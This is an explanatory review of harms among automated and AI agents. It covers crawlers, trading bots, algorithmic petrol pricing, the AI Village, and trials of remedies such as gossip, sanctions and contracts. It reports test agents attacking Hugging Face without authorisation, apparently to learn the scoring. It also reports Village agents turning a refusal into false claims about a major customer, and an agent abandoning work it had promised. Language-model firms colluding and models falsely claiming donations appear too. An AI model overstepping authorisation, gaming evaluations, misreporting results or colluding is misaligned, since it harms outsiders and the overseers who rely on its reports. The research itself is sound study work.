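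Crawlers also use up the site's spare capacity. Between January 2024 and spring 2025, the bandwidth Wikimedia needed for images and videos rose by 50%, mostly because of automated downloads. When former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, many people watched a video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan, which doubled normal network traffic. Crawlers had already taken some of the capacity available for such a surge, and a few of Wikimedia's connections filled up for about an hour, so some readers had to wait for pages to load.

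Wikimedia may have contributed to the problem. In a comment under the article by Mueller and colleagues, a member of the newsletter that republished it pointed out that Wikimedia had offered no bulk download of its media files for more than a decade, so even considerate operators had no better way to get them. Mueller replied that bots also scraped material that Wikimedia did offer in bulk, and that their operators probably preferred tools that worked on every site. A bulk download might therefore help with some operators, but not with those who want a single tool.

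Crawler operators may lose little when they damage the resource they use, unlike the herdsmen in the tragedy of the commons. In *Thank you, AI*, the software developer kraxel (2026) describes giving up his own code server rather than fighting scrapers in his spare time. He moved his projects to GitHub and GitLab, two large hosting companies, where crawlers can presumably still find them. The operators who had overloaded his server therefore lost almost nothing, which leaves them little reason to hold back even if they think about the long term.

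All these figures come from the affected organisations, and the crawlers are difficult to identify. DeVault saw requests from tens of thousands of addresses, mostly home connections, none of which made more than one request in any period he measured. Wikimedia recognised bots partly because they did not run the scripts that a normal browser runs, so a bot that imitates a browser more closely would go undetected. According to heise online's *Wikipedia: Bot traffic increasingly disguises itself as human*, many bots passed as readers in May and June 2025, and Wikipedia had to revise its visitor counts. Search engines also send crawlers, so not all the load comes from AI developers. The burden on hosts is well documented, but there is little good evidence of how much of it any one company caused.

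### Trading bots and failed transactions

On a blockchain, many computers keep a shared record of payments and trades. They add transactions in blocks, and each block has limited room. If a token is cheaper on one exchange than on another, a bot can buy it on the first and sell it on the second, but usually only the fastest bot profits. The other bots' transactions fail, but still take up room in the block and cost their senders a small fee.

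Suppose the price difference is worth $10, a failed attempt costs a tenth of a cent in fees, and 1,000 bots each send one transaction. If every bot has an equal chance, its expected gain is one cent, ten times the fee. Each bot therefore has reason to try, and 999 useless transactions enter the record. Bots would start to drop out only if the fee rose to about a cent.

Zheng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Does My Transaction Fail?*, collected more than 1.5 billion failed transactions from over 72 million blocks on Solana, a blockchain with very low fees. They sorted the senders into bots and people, and found that about 58% of the bots' transactions failed. The count of failures is unusually complete because every transaction is public, but senders are not identified, so the split between bots and people is an estimate. The failure rate does not measure how long other users had to wait.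 Some transactions also fail because of ordinary errors, so the total overstates the waste caused by competition.

### Pricing software at German petrol stations

The price agreements among simulated sellers raise the question of whether real pricing software also keeps prices high. The best-known field evidence comes from Germany, where petrol stations must report every price change to a public authority. Software that sets prices automatically became widely available there in about 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2020) used these records to compare stations before and after they adopted the software.

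There was no public list of the stations that used the software, so Assad and colleagues looked for sudden shifts in how often a station changed its price, how large those changes were and how quickly it responded to its rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures shifted at about the same time.

In areas with exactly two stations, margins (retail price minus wholesale cost) rose by 28% where both stations had adopted the software, but did not change where only one had. Margins also did not rise at stations with no local competitor. If the software had raised margins by predicting demand better or cutting costs, it should have helped those stations too, so the pattern suggests that it weakened competition. Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software, which would be consistent with two programs slowly learning not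 to undercut each other.

Other explanations remain. Stations may have adopted the software because their owners already expected higher margins, perhaps after a change in local traffic. To address this, Assad and colleagues predicted each station's adoption from adoption by the rest of its brand. A head office's decision is less likely to depend on traffic near one station, although a brand may also change its pricing policy when it buys the software. Random mistakes in identifying adopters are less of a concern, because they would mix adopters with non-adopters and make the measured difference smaller.

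Assad and colleagues did not observe the programs' rules or the instructions that managers gave them. If both stations bought from the same supplier, similar software might have raised prices without any learning. Calvano's team could force one of its simulated programs to cut its price and watch the other retaliate, but researchers cannot run that test on two competing petrol stations. The study gives good reason to think that joint adoption raised margins, but much weaker evidence of how it did so.

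Most drivers still have to drive to work when petrol costs a little more, so much of the stations' gain was probably a transfer from drivers rather than a loss of social welfare.

### Who chose the harmful behaviour

In most of these cases, a person chose the harmful behaviour and a program carried it out. For example, Gnutella users decided whether to share a folder, and traders decided to have bots send transactions that were likely to fail. The cases are therefore evidence more about owners' incentives than about how artificial agents decide.

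The crawlers are harder to classify. Willis and colleagues cite them as a real example of AI systems that degrade a shared resource, but describe the overload as accidental. A badly set speed limit could overload a small server by accident, but it would not explain the crawlers that DeVault describes, which ignored his site's list of pages that bots should avoid, disguised themselves as ordinary browsers and adapted when he blocked them. Somebody probably designed them to do this. DeVault calls such behaviour malicious, but by the definition used here it is self-interested, because the operators want the data and gain nothing from the outages. DeVault (2025) explains in *You cannot have our user's data* that SourceHut's terms allow automated collection for archives and open-access research, so an operator with such a purpose would have had permission without a disguise.

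DeVault had seen similar behaviour from people with no interest in AI. In about 2021, cryptocurrency miners used SourceHut's free computing service, at times taking up all its capacity, until the company began to charge. Later, a Google service copied every project written in the Go programming language from SourceHut, repeatedly throughout the day. The miners knew they were taking something meant for others, whereas the Google engineers, on DeVault's account, had merely chosen a design that kept their own costs down at his expense.

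In petrol pricing, the owner and the program may each make part of the choice. The owner buys the software to raise profits, but if the program learns by itself that undercutting a rival isn't profitable, nobody has decided to keep prices high. The owner may not know why profits rose. If instead a manager set a minimum price, a person made the decision. The German records contain only prices, which would be the same in either case, so they can't be used to tell which happened.

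Language-model agents can make the harmful choice on their own. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test attacked the AI company Hugging Face without authorisation. METR (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the test was scored, while Anderson interprets the attack as an attempt to get the answers. Neither METR nor Anderson treats harm to the company as the agents' goal.

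### Ordinary failures in the AI Village

Investigators are drawn to dramatic incidents and seldom study the everyday work of language-model agents. One exception is the AI Village, a long-running project by the research group AI Digest. It has grown from four agents to 27, built by several developers. The agents work together for eight hours a day and can talk in a group chat, send email and use the web. Kozobarich followed them as an outside observer in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*.

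The agents usually share a goal for one to three weeks, such as reducing global poverty or raising money for charity. They therefore nearly meet the benevolent agent assumption, yet they often cooperate poorly. Kozobarich traces most of the failures to memory, trust and poor evidence.

After every 40 actions, an agent decides what to add to its memory file, and it shortens the file when it grows too long. Agents are more likely to keep their conclusions than the doubts attached to them. A note such as "that issue has been resolved" may remain after the agent has lost any record of how it checked. Other agents then read the claim and rely on it. The agents also write guides for newcomers and lists of lessons learned, but then fail to use them and repeat the same mistakes.

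The clearest harm to outsiders came from a website the agents built to help people find out which benefits they could claim. They offered it to charities. Heifer International, which works on hunger and poverty, sent a polite, probably automatic refusal, which the agents recorded as proof of interest. By the end of the campaign, they were telling other people that Heifer was using the tool to check more than 100 million potential beneficiaries.

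The agents' earlier records show that the claim about this customer grew as they repeated and rewrote it, which suggests that they were not lying for advantage. An observer who saw only the final emails might conclude that they were, since inventing such a customer would help the company's sales. The shared goal still mattered, because a claim that seemed to help the campaign was more likely to stay in memory than a refusal.

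Another agent, Sonnet 4.5, repeatedly promised to make progress and then stopped 80 minutes early. Kozobarich interprets this as avoidance of failure, although it would look like free-riding in a public goods game. The agent's sessions had been short and full of technical faults, it resumed work after repeated reminders, and it had no task of its own that it could have done with the time it saved.

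Only one of the projects that Kozobarich describes deliberately gave some agents opposing interests. The agents were building a role-playing game, and each day those that rolled a one on a virtual die had to sneak a reference to an egg into the game's code. The others tried to catch them. DeepSeek, one of the agents, examined some badly indented code by GPT-5, decided that the spaces spelled out a hidden message about eggs, and accused GPT-5 of sabotage. The group voted GPT-5 out, although there was no hidden message.

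Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, admitted in the group chat that it was a saboteur, then denied having admitted it. Another agent produced the timestamped chat log, but some agents could not find the message, and the agent that had first noticed the confession apologised for spreading unverified information. Sonnet 4.5 was in fact guilty, but the group doubted the report of its confession. The group had also removed another member that was probably innocent.

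Agents in the Village can also hold on to a false accusation after someone corrects it. The group voted out Claude Code, another agent, after a technical fault. A human administrator confirmed the fault the next day, but the agents let the vote stand. One recorded that Claude Code had been "falsely claiming platform issues". An agent that later relied on this note would have distrusted a partner that had done nothing wrong.

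Kozobarich describes the Village as a field site, not a controlled experiment. She reports striking episodes without counting how many similar tasks went well, and the agents' goals and tools changed over time, as did the group's membership. Readers therefore cannot tell from her account how often such agents fail, or whether a group with conflicting private goals would do worse. But she had access to the agents' chats and memory files, which let her find causes of these episodes that an outsider would have missed. The hosts of crawled websites have no such access to the programs that overload them, so they cannot trace causes in the same way.

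## Trials of remedies, and what they show about causes

Unlike observers of deployed systems, researchers who test a remedy can change one condition at a time. If they leave the agents' goals unchanged and the harm disappears, the condition they changed probably helped cause it. But a remedy can also work without removing the cause. A heavy charge for fishing would protect a lake even if the agents had overfished only because they misjudged how fast the stock regrows. A failed remedy also counts as evidence against the explanation it was based on.

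### Prices

If agents harm the group because they ignore the losses they cause others, charging them for those losses should stop the harm. In the twelve-agent orchard described earlier, an agent that picks an apple gains about 0.9 points overall, while the other eleven lose about 1 point in total. A charge of 1 point per apple, paid to the others, would make picking slightly unprofitable.

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, tested such charges on reinforcement-learning agents in groups of two, four and eight. In Harvest, an agent that picked an apple with fewer than four other apples nearby had to give the rest of the group up to 10 points. In Cleanup, the others had to give an agent up to 0.2 points for each piece of waste it removed. One agent proposed the exact amount, which applied only if every other agent accepted it.

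With these payments, groups earned more in both games than groups of agents that simply learned to maximise their own reward. The one exception was Harvest with two agents, where the orchard was so large that they seldom interfered with each other. This fits the explanation, because the charge had little harm to prevent. In an easier game, an eight-player prisoner's dilemma, each agent earns 8 points if all cooperate and 1 if all defect. Agents without payments learned to defect, while those with payments reached the best outcome.

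Another game has an ambulance stuck behind slower cars. The ambulance loses 100 points for each step of delay, and a car loses 1. Suppose a car can save the ambulance one step by waiting for five. The car has no reason to wait unless the ambulance pays it, but any payment between 5 and 100 points leaves both better off. Again, groups that could agree on payments did much better.

The lack of payments was only one obstacle. In Cleanup with four or eight agents, ordinary training worked poorly even with payments available. The agents first had to practise under randomly chosen payments before learning which ones to propose and accept. The researchers had also decided in advance which actions to charge or pay for, but in a less familiar system, a designer may not know which actions cause the damage.

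### Information about others

An agent that never meets the same partner twice faces no retaliation unless other agents learn what it did. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether gossip could make up for the lack of retaliation among language-model agents told to pursue their own interests. In each round of their game, a donor chose whether to give up some of its own payoff so that a recipient would gain more than the donor lost. The two then swapped roles and moved on to new partners.

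Suppose a donation lowers the donor's payoff by 1 and raises the recipient's by 5. If agents help only those with a clean record, a donor loses 1 now and gains 5 in the next round, so donating is worthwhile for any discount factor of at least 1/5. If nobody else learns what the donor did, the donor just loses 1. In the trial, the discount factor was 0.99, and recipients could post public comments about donors in one of five tones, from praise to criticism. The table shows how often donors gave, averaged over five runs.

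| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat | 0% | 94% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

Further tests suggest that the reasoning models gave because they expected a return. They mostly refused to give when the game had a known last round, even with gossip, and they gave less when the discount factor was lower. Some chat models gave often in the game with a known end, where a self-interested agent would not, so their generosity is weaker evidence about the effect of incentives.

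Zhu and colleagues also tested whether agents could profit from false gossip. They added two agents that never donated, praised each other and spread false criticism of everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than these two, because they checked the comments against their own experience. When donors could report on themselves, some weaker models kept their money and claimed to have given it, but this lowered their long-term earnings. However, the two colluders followed a fixed plan, and a capable model might find a more profitable lie.

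Reputation had a much smaller effect in *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). *CoopEval* tested six language models that were told to maximise their own points in four social dilemmas. It scored earnings on a scale from 0% if everyone defects to 100% if everyone cooperates. Groups scored 7% when they played once without any remedy, and 32% when players met a new partner each round and saw that partner's last three rounds.

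Such a record can be misleading. If A refuses to help B because B has cheated others, a later partner sees only that A refused. Tewolde and colleagues therefore tried adding the histories of a partner's earlier partners, but the score with this addition was 23%. The reported uncertainties, 14 and 10 percentage points, are larger than the difference between the two scores, so the extra detail may not have lowered cooperation, but it clearly didn't solve the problem. The models also cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history, so a good record brought little reward.

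These results don't necessarily conflict with the gossip trial, since Tewolde and colleagues mixed different models, gave each game only an 80% chance of another round, and showed players bare records instead of comments. The last difference probably matters, because when Zhu and colleagues replaced comments with a 0 or 1, cooperation fell sharply unless the agents had been told which number was good, and several models did worse even when they had been told.

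### Inferring motives from who benefits

Gossip helps only if someone saw the misconduct and reports it honestly. Whitsel and Turner's trust system, CATS (Context-based Agent Trust System), instead lets an agent judge others from their behaviour and its effects. Whitsel argued that no single way of deciding whom to trust may work in every situation, so the system also switches strategies. It has four parts:

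- **Track** turns observations into beliefs about each agent, such as "this bidder is aggressive". Each belief has a confidence between −1 and 1, which rises as supporting observations accumulate.
- **Analyze** infers motives and relationships from whom an agent's actions benefit. These conclusions last from one decision to the next but fade if new observations stop supporting them.
- **Contextualize** compares the beliefs with a library of known situations, such as an auction with colluding bidders, and selects the strategy listed for the best match. If nothing matches well, it uses a default.
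- **Execute** follows that strategy until the situation changes.

Suppose an honest buyer values an item at 100 and the next honest bidder values it at 70. In an open auction with rising bids, the price should stop at about 70. If the suspicious bidder from the earlier example, who always bids high and never wins, keeps bidding up to 95, the buyer pays 95 and the seller receives 25 more.

A single auction is weak evidence, because the bidder may really have valued the item at 95. CATS counts how often a pattern occurs and uses Bayesian inference to update the probability that the bidder works for the seller. Suppose that probability starts at 5%, an honest bidder would win a quarter of such auctions, and a seller's accomplice would win none. The probability then rises to 48% after ten auctions without a win and 94% after twenty.

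A bidder with little money would also keep losing, but it would not bid high. CATS therefore combines three signs: the bidder is aggressive, it seldom wins, and its actions benefit the seller disproportionately more than itself. CATS can then choose a cautious strategy, such as having the buyer drop out at 80 and leave the accomplice to pay for the item. If the suspicion is wrong, the buyer has given up an item worth 100 to it.

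Whitsel and Turner tested CATS in Liar's Dice, a bluffing game in which players decide whether to believe claims about hidden dice. Each scenario ran for 36,000 games, enough to make even the rarest roll, five sixes, more than 99% likely to occur. The 25 scenarios varied in whether CATS or an agent that chose at random played, whether some players colluded, and whether anything else changed, such as an honest newcomer joining. Each of the other agents kept to one strategy, and CATS could choose among those strategies.

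When colluders were present, CATS made significantly more correct decisions than the other agents and was significantly more successful. Other strategies that adapted to events became significantly less accurate when colluders joined, while CATS stayed as accurate or improved slightly. Without colluders, its advantage was not statistically significant. It did no better than its peers when they all played by chance, and worse when they were all altruists. Since CATS had no strategy that the others lacked, its gains probably came from recognising when to use each one.

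The evidence comes from one toy game, and the designers wrote the library of situations by hand. Whitsel and Turner acknowledge that CATS may respond badly to a situation the library does not cover. The size of the gain is also unclear. They measure an agent's strength as

(*w* − *l*)/(*w* + *l*),

where *w* is its wins and *l* its losses. This always lies between −1 and 1, so two agents can differ by at most 2, yet the paper reports gains of more than 2.6 over the second-best strategy. The figure must be in another unit, which the paper does not give. If it means percentage points, CATS won about 1.3 more games in every hundred. Over 36,000 games, even such a small gain would be statistically significant.

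Kerr's *Addressing the Issues of Coalitions and Collusion in Multiagent Systems* applies a similar idea to whole groups. His method records how much each agent benefits every other agent, then groups those that benefit the same agents. For example, it would group three reviewers who all praise the same two sellers and nobody else. A statistical test then separates likely coalitions from chance groupings. In simulations, the method made an existing reputation system more resistant to collusion. The method cannot distinguish harmful coalitions from others, and Kerr notes that some are harmless or even desirable.

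### Sanctions

Agents may collude because nobody has told them not to, or because they gain by it. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish between these explanations. They simulated markets in which two firms run by language models repeatedly chose how much of two products to make. Making more of a product lowered its price. The firms could avoid competing if each left one product to the other.

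The researchers ran 90 markets without a rule, 90 in which the prompt forbade collusion, and 90 with published rules that software enforced. The software issued warnings, then fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profit, and finally suspensions. Because the software imposed the penalties, neither firm had to pay to punish the other, unlike agents in a public goods game.

| Outcome | No rule | Written ban | Enforced rules |
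|---|---|---|---|
| Markets with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average severity (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written ban made no reliable difference, and average severity rose from 2.93 to 3.60 when both firms used GPT-5 Mini. This makes it unlikely that the firms colluded merely because they had not been told to stop. Enforcement changed what they could expect to earn. If dividing the market is worth 300 a round to a firm and the penalty is 600, the firm does better to stop once the chance of punishment exceeds one half.

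The fines may not account for the whole effect. Firms under the enforced rules also received a notice each round with their current status and advice on how to return to good standing. A trial with notices but no fines would show how much the notices contributed. The threat of sanctions alone also did not secure obedience. The software issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and only nine of the 90 markets had no sanctions.

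Severity also measured how far the firms divided the market, not how much customers paid. Suppose a product's price is 100 minus half the total output, and the firms together produce 80 units, so the price is 60. If each firm cuts its output by a quarter, the price rises to 70, but their market shares and the severity score stay the same. The software checked for firms that changed output together, so it might have detected this. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues name this kind of gaming as a risk but did not test whether firms could profit from it.

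### Binding agreements

Agents can also design penalties for one another if something outside them enforces the agreement. Christoffersen and colleagues illustrate this with a prisoner's dilemma. Two agents get −1 each if both cooperate and −2 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 0 and the other gets −3. If they agree that a defector gives the other 1.5, a lone defector ends up with −1.5, which is worse than the −1 it would get by cooperating.

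| Partner's choice | Payoff from cooperating | Payoff from defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | −1 | −1.5 |
| Defect | −1.5 | −2 |

Under the contract, an agent does better by cooperating, whatever its partner does. The same study also tested agents that could give each other points but could not commit to doing so. These agents kept defecting in the prisoner's dilemma. Once an agent has received cooperation, it has no reason to give points in return. Both groups could transfer the same number of points, so the agents without contracts defected because they could not commit.

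Tewolde and colleagues had each language model propose a contract. The players then voted on the proposals and decided whether to accept the winner. They also tried mediators, programs that play for anyone who delegates to them. A mediator might cooperate if everyone delegates and defect otherwise. The table compares these remedies with repeated play against the same partner, first in a mixed population of models and then after a simulation in which users switched to models that earned more.

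| Remedy | Mixed population | After users switched |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repeated play | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

The models had the same selfish instructions throughout, so selfishness alone does not explain the losses. The models' skill also matters. Any of these remedies can in theory sustain full cooperation, but GPT-4o sometimes recognised that delegating was its best choice and still acted at random to remain unpredictable. Imitation had the opposite effect in the study by Willis and colleagues, where it spread selfish strategies through large groups. Whether competition between models helps or harms a group therefore depends on what the rules reward.

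Some models profited from the contracts at others' expense. On a scale where universal defection is 0% and full cooperation is 100%, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 114% in the mixed population, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 56% and GPT-4o scored 45%. No outcome in these games gives the group more than full cooperation does, so a model can score above 100% only if other players earn less than they would under full cooperation.

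Christoffersen and colleagues proved that an agent with the sole right to propose a contract can take the entire gain. In their prisoner's dilemma, the proposer could demand a signing fee of 1, leaving itself with 0 and its partner with −2, the same as the partner would get without a contract. Limiting payments would make the division fairer, but might rule out the contract that is best for the group.

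Binding agreements can also harm people outside them. Tewolde and colleagues warn that tools for cooperation can support collusion. Sellers with an enforceable contract could keep prices high without trusting one another, and this would count as a success in a trial that measured only the sellers' earnings.

### The costs of enforcement

Monitoring uses computing time that agents could spend on their own work. Rehák and colleagues, drawing on the economics of crime, count such losses as part of the damage that misconduct does. If each of ten agents spends 3% of its time checking the others, the group loses 30% of one agent's work, which is worthwhile only if the checks prevent a larger loss. CATS's poor result among altruists suggests that suspicion itself can do harm when there are no selfish agents to catch.

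When misconduct is rare, a larger share of accusations are also false. Suppose 2 of 100 bidders work for sellers, and a detector catches both but wrongly flags 5% of the honest bidders. It flags about seven bidders, five of them innocent. The enforcement software in the market trial reduced this risk by requiring repeated evidence before suspending a firm, and it blocked 244 requests for suspension. CATS lets old suspicions fade. This might have helped the agents wrongly expelled in the AI Village, whose accusers kept the charges in their notes.

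An agent that accepts a short-term loss for a common gain is especially easy to misjudge. In the earlier example of ten agents and two message formats, the first agent to switch to the better format drops from 9 points to zero, and each of the others loses a point. By Rehák and colleagues' definitions, the switch is irrationally adversarial because it harms both the agent and the group. Yet all ten would be better off if enough others followed. If the group expels the first agent to switch, it stays on the old format.
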